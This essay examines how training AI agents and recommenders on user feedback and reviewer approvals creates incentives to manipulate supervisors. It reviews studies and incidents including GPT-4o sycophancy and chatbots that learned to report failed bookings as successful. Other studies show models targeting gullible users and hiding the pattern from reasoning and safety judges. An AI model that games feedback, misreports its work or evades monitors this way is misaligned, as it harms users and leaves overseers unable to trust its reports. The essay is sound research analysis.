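Another remedy is to use the feedback that people would have given if the agent had not influenced them. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward someone will write on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that the person would have written if the agent had never been switched on, writing the note does not raise its reward.

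Farquhar and colleagues show that several such proposals share a structure. They call a state "delicate" if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's preferences. Their agents learn from the reward they would have received if the delicate state had developed as it would under some default behaviour. In one test, an agent can take a long route to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a short route for a reward of 10. When the researchers calculate the reward as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long route.

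A developer could base the reward for patches on approvals from reviewers who have not worked with the new agent. This would remove the reward for changing the supervisors, but not for misleading them. Suppose the existing reviewers accept 45% of faulty patches because they have stopped reading carefully. Fresh reviewers still accept only 20%, so the overall acceptance rate falls from 80% back to 72.5%, and the agent gains nothing from the existing reviewers' carelessness. But if the existing reviewers accept 45% because the agent has become better at disguising faults, fresh reviewers will miss those faults too, and the overall rate will stay at 80%.

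Farquhar and colleagues also say that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do it much harm. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. The caution of a supervisor who approves a hundred patches a week may well be less stable.

A simpler approach is to train a reward model once and then freeze it, so that later changes in the supervisors can't affect the scores. Carroll and colleagues show that this can go wrong too. If the developer trained the reward model while the team was skimming, it will keep giving higher scores to patches that appeal to people who skim, even after the team has started to read properly. They call this lock-in. Retraining may not fix it, because people used to skimming may keep approving the same kinds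 of patches.

A frozen reward model can even encourage the agent to influence its supervisors in new ways. If the model has learned that engineers like quick reviews, the agent may get the most reward by making engineers more trusting, since trusting engineers review quickly.

### When changing the supervisor is a good thing

Most teams would welcome a coding agent that changes a reviewer by explaining a subtle class of bug. Forbidding all influence would therefore be a mistake, but the acceptance rate is a poor guide to which influence to allow. Suppose that, in the opening example, the agent's explanations lead reviewers to accept 5% of faulty patches instead of 20%. The acceptance rate falls from 72.5% to 68%. Even if the explanations also helped reviewers recognise good code, so that they accepted 99% of correct patches, the rate would be only 70.8%. Both rates are below the original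 72.5%, so a reward based on acceptance would train the agent to stop teaching.

To say which changes are good, someone has to decide whose judgement counts, the supervisor's before the change or after it. Carroll and colleagues set this out by letting the reward function depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which the AI system can affect. At each step t, the person in state θ_t gives the system's action a reward, and the developer has to choose which state of mind should do the scoring:

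- Real-time reward scores each step by the person's state at that moment, as recommender systems do when they learn from clicks.
- Final reward scores everything by the person's state at the end. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard training on human preferences resembles this, because annotators judge an answer after it has had its chance to persuade them.
- Initial reward scores everything by the person's state at the start, as a frozen reward model may do.

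The difference shows in the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points at the first step because Bob objects, then gains 100 at every later step because he now approves. With real-time reward, converting Bob is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps. With final reward, it is the best policy even if there is only one step. With initial reward, the system leaves Bob alone, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when training began, it keeps him that way.

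Telemetry is mostly real-time reward, so it reflects how the supervisor judges work at that moment. If an engineer has slipped into skimming patches before approving them, those approvals count as much in the log as earlier, more careful ones.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each of them either permits harmful influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system may do nothing useful. One of the cautious ones comes closest to separating teaching from manipulation. It allows a policy π only if every state of mind the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing:

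expected reward of π under θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under θ, for every θ

Teaching a reviewer to spot bugs would probably pass the test, because the reviewer would welcome it beforehand and be glad of it later. Making a careful reviewer complacent would fail, because the reviewer would object beforehand, even if content afterwards. The test is so strict that only doing nothing passes it in the Bob example. It also requires the developer to know how supervisors would judge the agent in states of mind they haven't yet reached. Carroll and colleagues assume this knowledge in their examples, but approval logs don't contain it.

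## What happened when products were optimised for engagement

Consumer platforms were training software on people's behaviour long before coding agents existed. Recommender systems, which select the videos or posts each person sees, typically predict what the person will do with each item and rank the items by those predictions. Each company therefore has to choose which behaviour counts as success. YouTube and Facebook both changed their choice, for reasons that are fairly well documented.

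### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until March 2012, YouTube recommended videos by how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compares this to suggesting a television programme because many people flicked past it. Ranking by clicks favoured videos with misleading titles or racy thumbnails, which people opened and then abandoned. YouTube therefore made watch time the leading signal and later extended the change to search results.

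YouTube said it now favoured suggestions that would increase a viewer's total watch time, including time spent on later videos. This target penalises clickbait, but it also rewards anything else that keeps people watching. The company took more watching as a sign that viewers were happier, and pointed out that it would also bring in more revenue.

Views on YouTube immediately fell by 20%, while watch time rose. But in 2021 YouTube acknowledged that some watch time is worth more than the rest. The employee who wrote that account, who had helped build the recommendation system, admitted to staying up late watching random videos. YouTube had started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because most people don't fill in surveys, it trained a model to predict their answers and checked the predictions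 against real answers it had held back.

Satisfaction was still the wrong target for some subjects, since a viewer can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube added human evaluators who use published guidelines to assess accuracy and reputation. Their assessments can override the other signals.

Cursor's move from counting Tab presses to counting edits that survive resembles the switch from clicks to watch time. Asking engineers whether they were satisfied would resemble the surveys and have the same weakness, because an engineer can be satisfied with a patch whose bug they haven't found.

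Engagement and quality don't always conflict. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. YouTube has an interest in reporting this, but the result is what we would expect if such videos attract viewers at first but put them off over time.

### Facebook gives points for conversation

Facebook changed its target in January 2018. According to Fortune (2018), Mark Zuckerberg told its product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and instead help people have "more meaningful social interactions", even though people would probably spend less time on the site. Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would favour posts that started conversations. To do this, Facebook would predict which posts each person would want to interact with.

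To do this, Facebook had to assign points to each type of interaction. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, gives the values from January 2018 as 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a written comment. These values do not distinguish friendly comments from furious ones.

Facebook chose the weights with some care. KVIA, reporting on an internal document, says the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and used the answers to adjust the weights. But people who value comments from friends may not value whatever posts attract the most comments, and the survey could establish the first preference without providing much evidence about the second.

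A *Wall Street Journal* report in a hearing record of the U.S. Congress (2021) draws on internal Facebook documents. A team of the company's data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", including politics and news. Other memos found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Some European political parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to get a better response on the platform. The newspaper selected these findings, and they don't show how large any of the effects were. They suggest that the target influenced the people who wrote posts as well as those who read them.

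Facebook kept adding explicit feedback from users. Its *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes asking people to list their closest friends, then looking for patterns in their activity, such as appearing in the same photos, that would identify other people's close friends.

### What people wanted from Twitter

Memos of this kind can't show that a ranking gives people things they don't want, because users also choose whom to follow. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Twitter that separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of those choices.

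In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, usually about twenty, in random order. Because every participant saw tweets from both feeds, the researchers could compare each person's answers about one feed with their answers about the other.

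Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The table shows how the tweets it chose differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with most recent tweets |
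|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the ones the ranking had not chosen. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so a team that looked only at usage would have considered it a clear success.

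Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what each person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Explicit feedback corrected some of the bias in the behavioural signals but introduced another, at least when the researchers could choose from only twenty tweets.

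The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet. Milli and colleagues cite a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking had no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards the other side. The audit is good evidence that optimising for engagement selects provocative material, but it doesn't show that the ranking made people easier to provoke. Similarly, in the coding case, an agent's persuasive summaries may win approvals without making its reviewers less careful.

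### Two identical sessions

A company can make this mistake even if it cares only about its users' happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

Their model treats a person as having an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The person looks at one item after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

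- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate side is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item leads the impulsive side straight on to the next one, whether or not the deliberate side has had enough.

The average length of a session and its average net value to the person are then

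length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the person wanted and the second covers the items they didn't want but looked at anyway. Suppose v = 3 and W = 1, so the person gains 2 from each wanted item and loses 1 from each unwanted one. Content A has q = 0.9 and p = 0, and content B has q = 0.8 and p = 5/6.

| | Content A | Content B |
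|---|---|---|
| Wanted items | 10 | 5 |
| Unwanted items | 0 | 5 |
| Session length | 10 | 10 |
| Net value to the person | 20 | 5 |

The company sees two sessions of ten items and can't tell them apart. If it then makes content B harder to put down, raising p and changing nothing else, sessions get longer. When they reach 15 items, of which the person wanted only five, the harm from the unwanted items cancels the benefit of the wanted ones, and the visit has no net value to the person. If p rises any further, the person stops visiting, so the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

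Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the version with the longest sessions always has no net value to the user. If the changes that make content harder to put down also make it better, engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge. The model is purely theoretical and gives no estimate of how often real products are in either situation. But it shows that collecting more session lengths wouldn't establish which situation a product is in, because session lengths don't record what the user wanted.

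### Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbot

Companies have applied the same approach to chatbots, which write their own material. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* describes a model for AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from its Llama 3.1 model. It released the last eight after the product's public launch in July 2024.

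The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two answers. Meta also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes or reacting with a thumbs-up.

Meta tested each new version against the existing one in a seven-day A/B test. Engagement breadth measured how regularly people used the product during the week, and engagement depth measured how much they used it, counting only people who used it at all. Meta also calculated a win rate, which is how often the preference model scored the new version's answer above the old version's for the same prompt. It calculated separate win rates for user conversations and internal testing conversations.

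| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
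| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta counts seven of the eight as improvements, although the results for version 8 were within the margin of error. The exception, version 12, had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic, and users engaged with it less deeply than with version 11. Meta concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of answers that the preference model couldn't score reliably.

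Afterwards, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It says that versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also done well at 66.5%. The gap between version 12's two win rates distinguishes it more clearly, at 27 percentage points compared with no more than 11 for any other version. One failure is too few to establish a rule, but a team copying Meta's approach should probably watch this gap at least as closely as the 65% limit.

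The evidence that Version 12 was a failure of telemetry is weak. The 70.7% came from a model of annotators' deliberate choices, which are explicit feedback, and Meta doesn't make clear whether predicted user behaviour contributed to that version's reward.

The case against rewarding predicted user behaviour directly comes from four biases that Meta found in its prediction models:

- **Delayed feedback.** The bias against clarifying questions, mentioned earlier, arose because users tended to save their thumbs-up for the concrete answer that came later. A coding agent would face the same problem if only its final patch could win approval.
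- **Ending bias.** People often gave a thumbs-up as a conversation ended, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The model could learn to value the flattery.
- **Different rates for different activities.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions was different for romantic role-play and for image generation, for example. A prediction model could do well by recognising the activity without judging the answer. Similarly, engineers may approve documentation changes more readily than changes to a payment system.
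- **Confounding context.** The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest answer. An engineer pleased with the previous three patches may likewise approve the fourth for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Only the first two clearly push the model towards worse answers. The other two mainly make the reward less informative, but they could also let a model raise its score by steering people towards activities or moods that bring more approval. Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta used the predictions only for rejection sampling, a milder method in which they help choose good answers for the model to imitate.

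Even so, Meta had a commercial reason to retrain quickly on recent conversations. When it trained one copy of a model on prompts from the latest version's conversations and another on prompts from earlier versions, the first had 10.6% more engagement depth. Rapid retraining means that a model learns from people it has recently influenced.

The cause of an unwanted habit was also hard to identify. In one experiment, Meta removed emojis from the answers before scoring them, so the reward could not favour emojis directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Similarly, if a coding agent started writing more reassuring summaries, that would not by itself prove that the reward favours reassurance.

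Some of Meta's improvements clearly went beyond engagement. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But a 19.4% increase in depth could come from better conversations, conversations that are harder to leave, or both, and an A/B test of usage can't show which.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to agree and please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

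OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users can favour agreeable answers.

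Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the offline and A/B results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised a problem with the model. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

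A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, so this episode is a warning against assuming that deliberate ratings are safe, rather than a failure of passive telemetry. A person who clicks a thumbs-up usually makes a quick judgement about a single answer, and being agreed with is pleasant. The A/B tests combined such ratings with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and they could miss the same problems as the reward they were meant to check. According to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still considers it useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Because the update changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. Experiments with simulated users can isolate that kind of effect much better.

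OpenAI responded by restoring the earlier model and adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the rollback, attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if people tire of flattery, because the model would then lose reward for it. But if people come to depend on flattery, the change would reward the model for making them dependent.

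### How far supervisors resemble consumers

None of these products is an example of a model learning to change a professional reviewer. Their users were mostly seeking company, entertainment or advice for themselves, whereas an engineer opens a patch because somebody has to check it, and usually wants to finish the review.

A video platform gains when people stay longer, but a coding agent rewarded for approvals gets no extra reward for a long review. Its reward favours patches that are quick to accept, so a team that followed the usual advice about engagement and checked for excessive use would be checking for the wrong problem.

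The impulsive behaviour in Kleinberg and colleagues' model carries over more easily, since an engineer can press "approve" as automatically as a guest takes another potato chip. In their model, users leave when a visit is no longer worth anything, and the company notices. Many workplaces lack this safeguard. Engineers may have to keep using a tool their employer has chosen, so approvals could keep rising long after the reviews had stopped catching anything.

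Supervisors have other protections. They may have to answer for a bug they approved, and they are trained to recognise many faults. Even if an agent wins over one supervisor, a colleague or an automated test may catch what that supervisor misses. These protections probably make supervisors harder to influence than someone chatting to an AI character, though nobody has measured by how much. Yu, Jia and colleagues followed code reviewers who had such responsibilities and still became more willing to approve agents' work with experience, perhaps partly because their trust was justified.

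In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared manipulative and neutral chatbot answers in eleven situations. They readily noticed invasions of privacy and obvious bias, but often missed flattery and wordiness, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgement. Some recognised an answer as manipulative but still preferred it because it was comforting or convenient. The participants weren't professional reviewers, but an engineer checking unfamiliar code under time pressure is also focused on a task and likely to doubt their own judgement.

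The coding case is also worse because a coding agent writes both the patch and the summary that presents it, so training can adjust both directly. A recommender can only choose from what people have already posted, and European parties had to notice what Facebook rewarded before they could adapt to it.

The engineer's team has one large advantage over YouTube, because whether a patch contains a bug doesn't depend on how the engineer feels about it. YouTube had to ask viewers whether their time had been well spent, since nobody else could know. The team can run tests, have an expert review a random sample again, or trace later failures back to the original approvals. These checks take more work than reading a log, but they can reveal faults that the engineer sincerely believes aren't there.

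## What models learned from feedback they could influence

The GPT-4o episode couldn't isolate the effect of users' ratings, but an experiment can, by training a model on ratings and observing what it does to get high ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) did this with simulated users, because repeatedly training a model on real people's reactions would have been expensive and, in some of the scenarios studied, ethically difficult.

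### Four ways to earn a thumbs-up

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted each conversation in the top sixteenth as a thumbs-up and each one in the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, then began the next round with the updated model.

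The conversations came from four settings:

- **Therapy.** The user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drugs, and gives high ratings to a chatbot that encourages it.
- **Booking.** The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Users who go ahead have a good experience in the simulation, so they tend to rate later replies more highly.
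- **Politics.** The user's question reveals their opinion, and they like a chatbot that agrees.

In all four settings, harmful replies became more common within a few rounds and more extreme as training continued. Three Gemma 2 models also became more harmful, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

The booking setting is the most like a coding agent's work, because the agent knows something its user doesn't. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the tool had failed. After training, when the tool failed, the chatbot often told users the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. This could work even on users who weren't gullible, because they were rating what they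 could see. A coding agent could do the same by reporting that its tests had passed when they had failed to run.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and the booking tool failed every time. Their results show that models can learn these strategies in training, but not how often this would happen in a real product. They also show little about lasting changes in people, because each conversation began with a new user and lasted only one or two exchanges. For this reason, the researchers call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models did not become much more harmful. They attribute this to their training method, so slower forms of influence remain largely untested.

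### Targeting the few who can be influenced

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mixed groups of users. Some users, whom the chatbot could exploit, rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot saw notes about each user, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately.

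The word "gullible" might have made exploitable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues. When the only difference in the notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use the colour and picked up the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the two groups started with identical notes and messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with the others.

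Misbehavior that targets only some users is hard to find by spot-checking. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of those users.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators usually have some protection from manipulation, because the model knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. An engineer has less protection, since a coding agent sees their earlier messages and may keep notes about how they work.

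A later experiment used a cue close to scrutiny itself, namely how far each user trusted AI. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on simulated users who asked whether a delusion was true. Notes on past conversations showed each user's level of trust. In the paper's example, one kind of user asks the assistant to grade students' papers without human review, while the other plans to verify its information online. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with trusting users and for giving sensible answers to sceptical ones.

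The model learned to treat the two groups differently, and its written reasoning rarely explained why. A team therefore can't rely on reading the reasoning to detect this behavior. The researchers designed the reward to encourage the different treatment, so the result doesn't show that real feedback would teach it.

Biddulph and Carroll had more success with an alternative to training, in which a second AI model repeatedly rewrites the first model's instructions to raise the reward. The second model usually wrote the strategy openly into the instructions, and deleting those passages reduced the harmful behaviour. In most of these runs, though, the researchers had told the second model to look for ways to exploit the reward.

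### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues added examples from publicly available safety datasets to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, probably because they taught the model to behave well in other situations while the users' ratings kept rewarding it for behaving badly in this one.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini judge each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned from the borderline ones that remained and then produced worse ones. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often missed subtle steering. Showing it the booking errors and telling it that users could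 not see them did not help much.

With the filter in place, the booking chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and talked users out of booking instead. Both behaviours avoid admitting the error, but the second is harder for a judge to recognise as deceptive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that training models to be truthful can inadvertently reward subtler deception. A stronger judge than GPT-4o mini would probably catch more, although a stronger model might also find subtler ways to steer people.

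Standard tests barely detected the change. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and another checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user likes it. A third test measures how often the model completes sentences offensively. Scores often stayed the same after training, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

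The harmful behaviour extended beyond the exact conversations used in training. For example, one model trained on giving advice also lied about bookings. But the tests did not include the situations or the kinds of people that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the test scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a team that relied on the scores could have concluded that it had fixed the problem.

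### Human evaluators under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether real people who were trying to catch the mistakes of a model trained on human feedback would miss them. Experiments with simulated users can't show this. The study had 45 participants, who were paid more for correct judgements. Their situation was closer to a supervisor's than the situations in the other experiments.

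In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. The model had chosen one and written an argument for it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The training used automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For the reading task, these were two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

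| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became little or no more accurate. Most of the extra approval for the programs could have come from reviewers mistakenly accepting wrong ones. If about 35% of programs were correct both before and after training, the 18.3-point rise in acceptance of wrong programs would add 0.65 × 18.3, or about 12 points, to the approval rate. This is a rough estimate, because Wen and colleagues measured acceptance of wrong outputs on problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

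The trained model's incorrect programs were more tangled and harder to read. They also often passed all the evaluators' tests, whereas the earlier model's incorrect programs usually failed the first one. This matches the earlier example of an agent whose faults become less noticeable.

The evaluators stayed as diligent as before. They spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, up from 540 on the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. A team monitoring dwell time would have seen no sign of a problem, or even a slight increase in care, while its reviewers accepted far more faulty work.

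### A dispute over the reading task

The reading results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated users, and all three accept that training on feedback can encourage deception, but they doubt that this experiment shows it happening in ordinary training.

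They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and giving it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as it had in the original experiment. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not improve, but the choice of model or the way they prompted it must also have affected the result. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

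*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that many companies also have to shorten their inputs. The researchers withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

Their second point applies more strongly to telemetry than to ordinary annotation, because approval logs include approvals from people who never opened the file. A model trained on those approvals gets rewarded for work that merely looks right. But a coding agent can usually read the code it is changing, so it has a chance to be right, unlike the model in the reading task. When Chandna and colleagues gave their model that chance, training made it more accurate. The danger is probably greatest on tasks that are too hard for the agent, where trying to be correct brings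 it less reward.

The programming results have held up better. The study's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A more basic weakness is the sample of only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more mistakes after the models were trained, but the average increase barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The models were also small by today's standards, and nobody has published a replication of the human study with a current coding agent.

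### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters, chose between the messages, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the characters thought. Both methods reward whatever the audience chooses, much as a telemetry reward does.

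The researchers found that harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons. The largest relative increase was 189%, for disinformation in one model's social media posts, but this was a rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

It is also unclear how much the harmful content helped. One method increased misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches by 57%, from 0.9% to 1.4%, with almost no gain in sales. When real people compared pitches from the Llama model, they preferred the trained version 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. But misrepresentation had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, far too little to account for the gain. Most of the gain must have come from changes the researchers' check did not count as misleading. The close match between real people and simulated shoppers is still useful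 evidence that training against a simulated audience can produce text that persuades people.

The best evidence on feedback from real users is still Meta's experiment with hearts. The version that weighted hearts most heavily used "bye" in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.7% and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score from the reward model fell by 16%. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the model had learned a real pattern in user behavior. Meta spotted the farewells by reading conversations, but the researchers warn that this method won't scale and can miss subtler changes.

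### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trained a model on supervisors' dwell time, hesitation or keystrokes and then measured whether the supervisors had changed. Such an experiment may exist in a less prominent paper or inside a company, but the studies above cover only parts of it.

| Study | Source of the reward | What it measured in real people |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Nothing |
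| Biddulph and Carroll | A reward that paid for agreeing with trusting users | Nothing |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models and simple tests | How accurately they judged each output |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences' choices | Which sales pitch they preferred |
| Han and colleagues | Hearts from real users | How often they sent hearts |
| Chang and colleagues | Preferences predicted from mouse and gaze data | Which answers they preferred |
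| Yu and colleagues | None, because they trained no model | How their reviewing changed with experience |

Among the training studies, Chang and colleagues came closest, but they didn't check whether their models changed how people read. Yu and colleagues followed the same reviewers over time, but they couldn't tell whether any reward had caused the change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, using conversations about public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, but it doesn't examine what models learn when developers train them on people's reactions.

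The results from explicit feedback still support some conclusions about telemetry, because training raises whatever number the developer chooses, whether or not a person meant to provide it. If a false report of success earns a thumbs-up, it will probably also earn a quick approval. The results don't show that professional supervisors would keep skimming after the model changed, or that a model could learn to make them do so.

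Expertise may offer less protection against deception than a team would hope. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who know about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived as other people. But an engineer's knowledge of the code may help more than knowledge of AI does.

### Whether passive signals would be better or worse

Telemetry could make the problem worse because people can't easily withhold it. An engineer who realises that a summary was flattering can decide not to give a thumbs-up, but can't erase the record of approving the patch in three seconds. People also tend to know when they have given a rating, but few would notice their pauses getting shorter over a month. If they knew that software was timing them, they might leave patches open to look careful, which would make the log less useful without improving the reviews.

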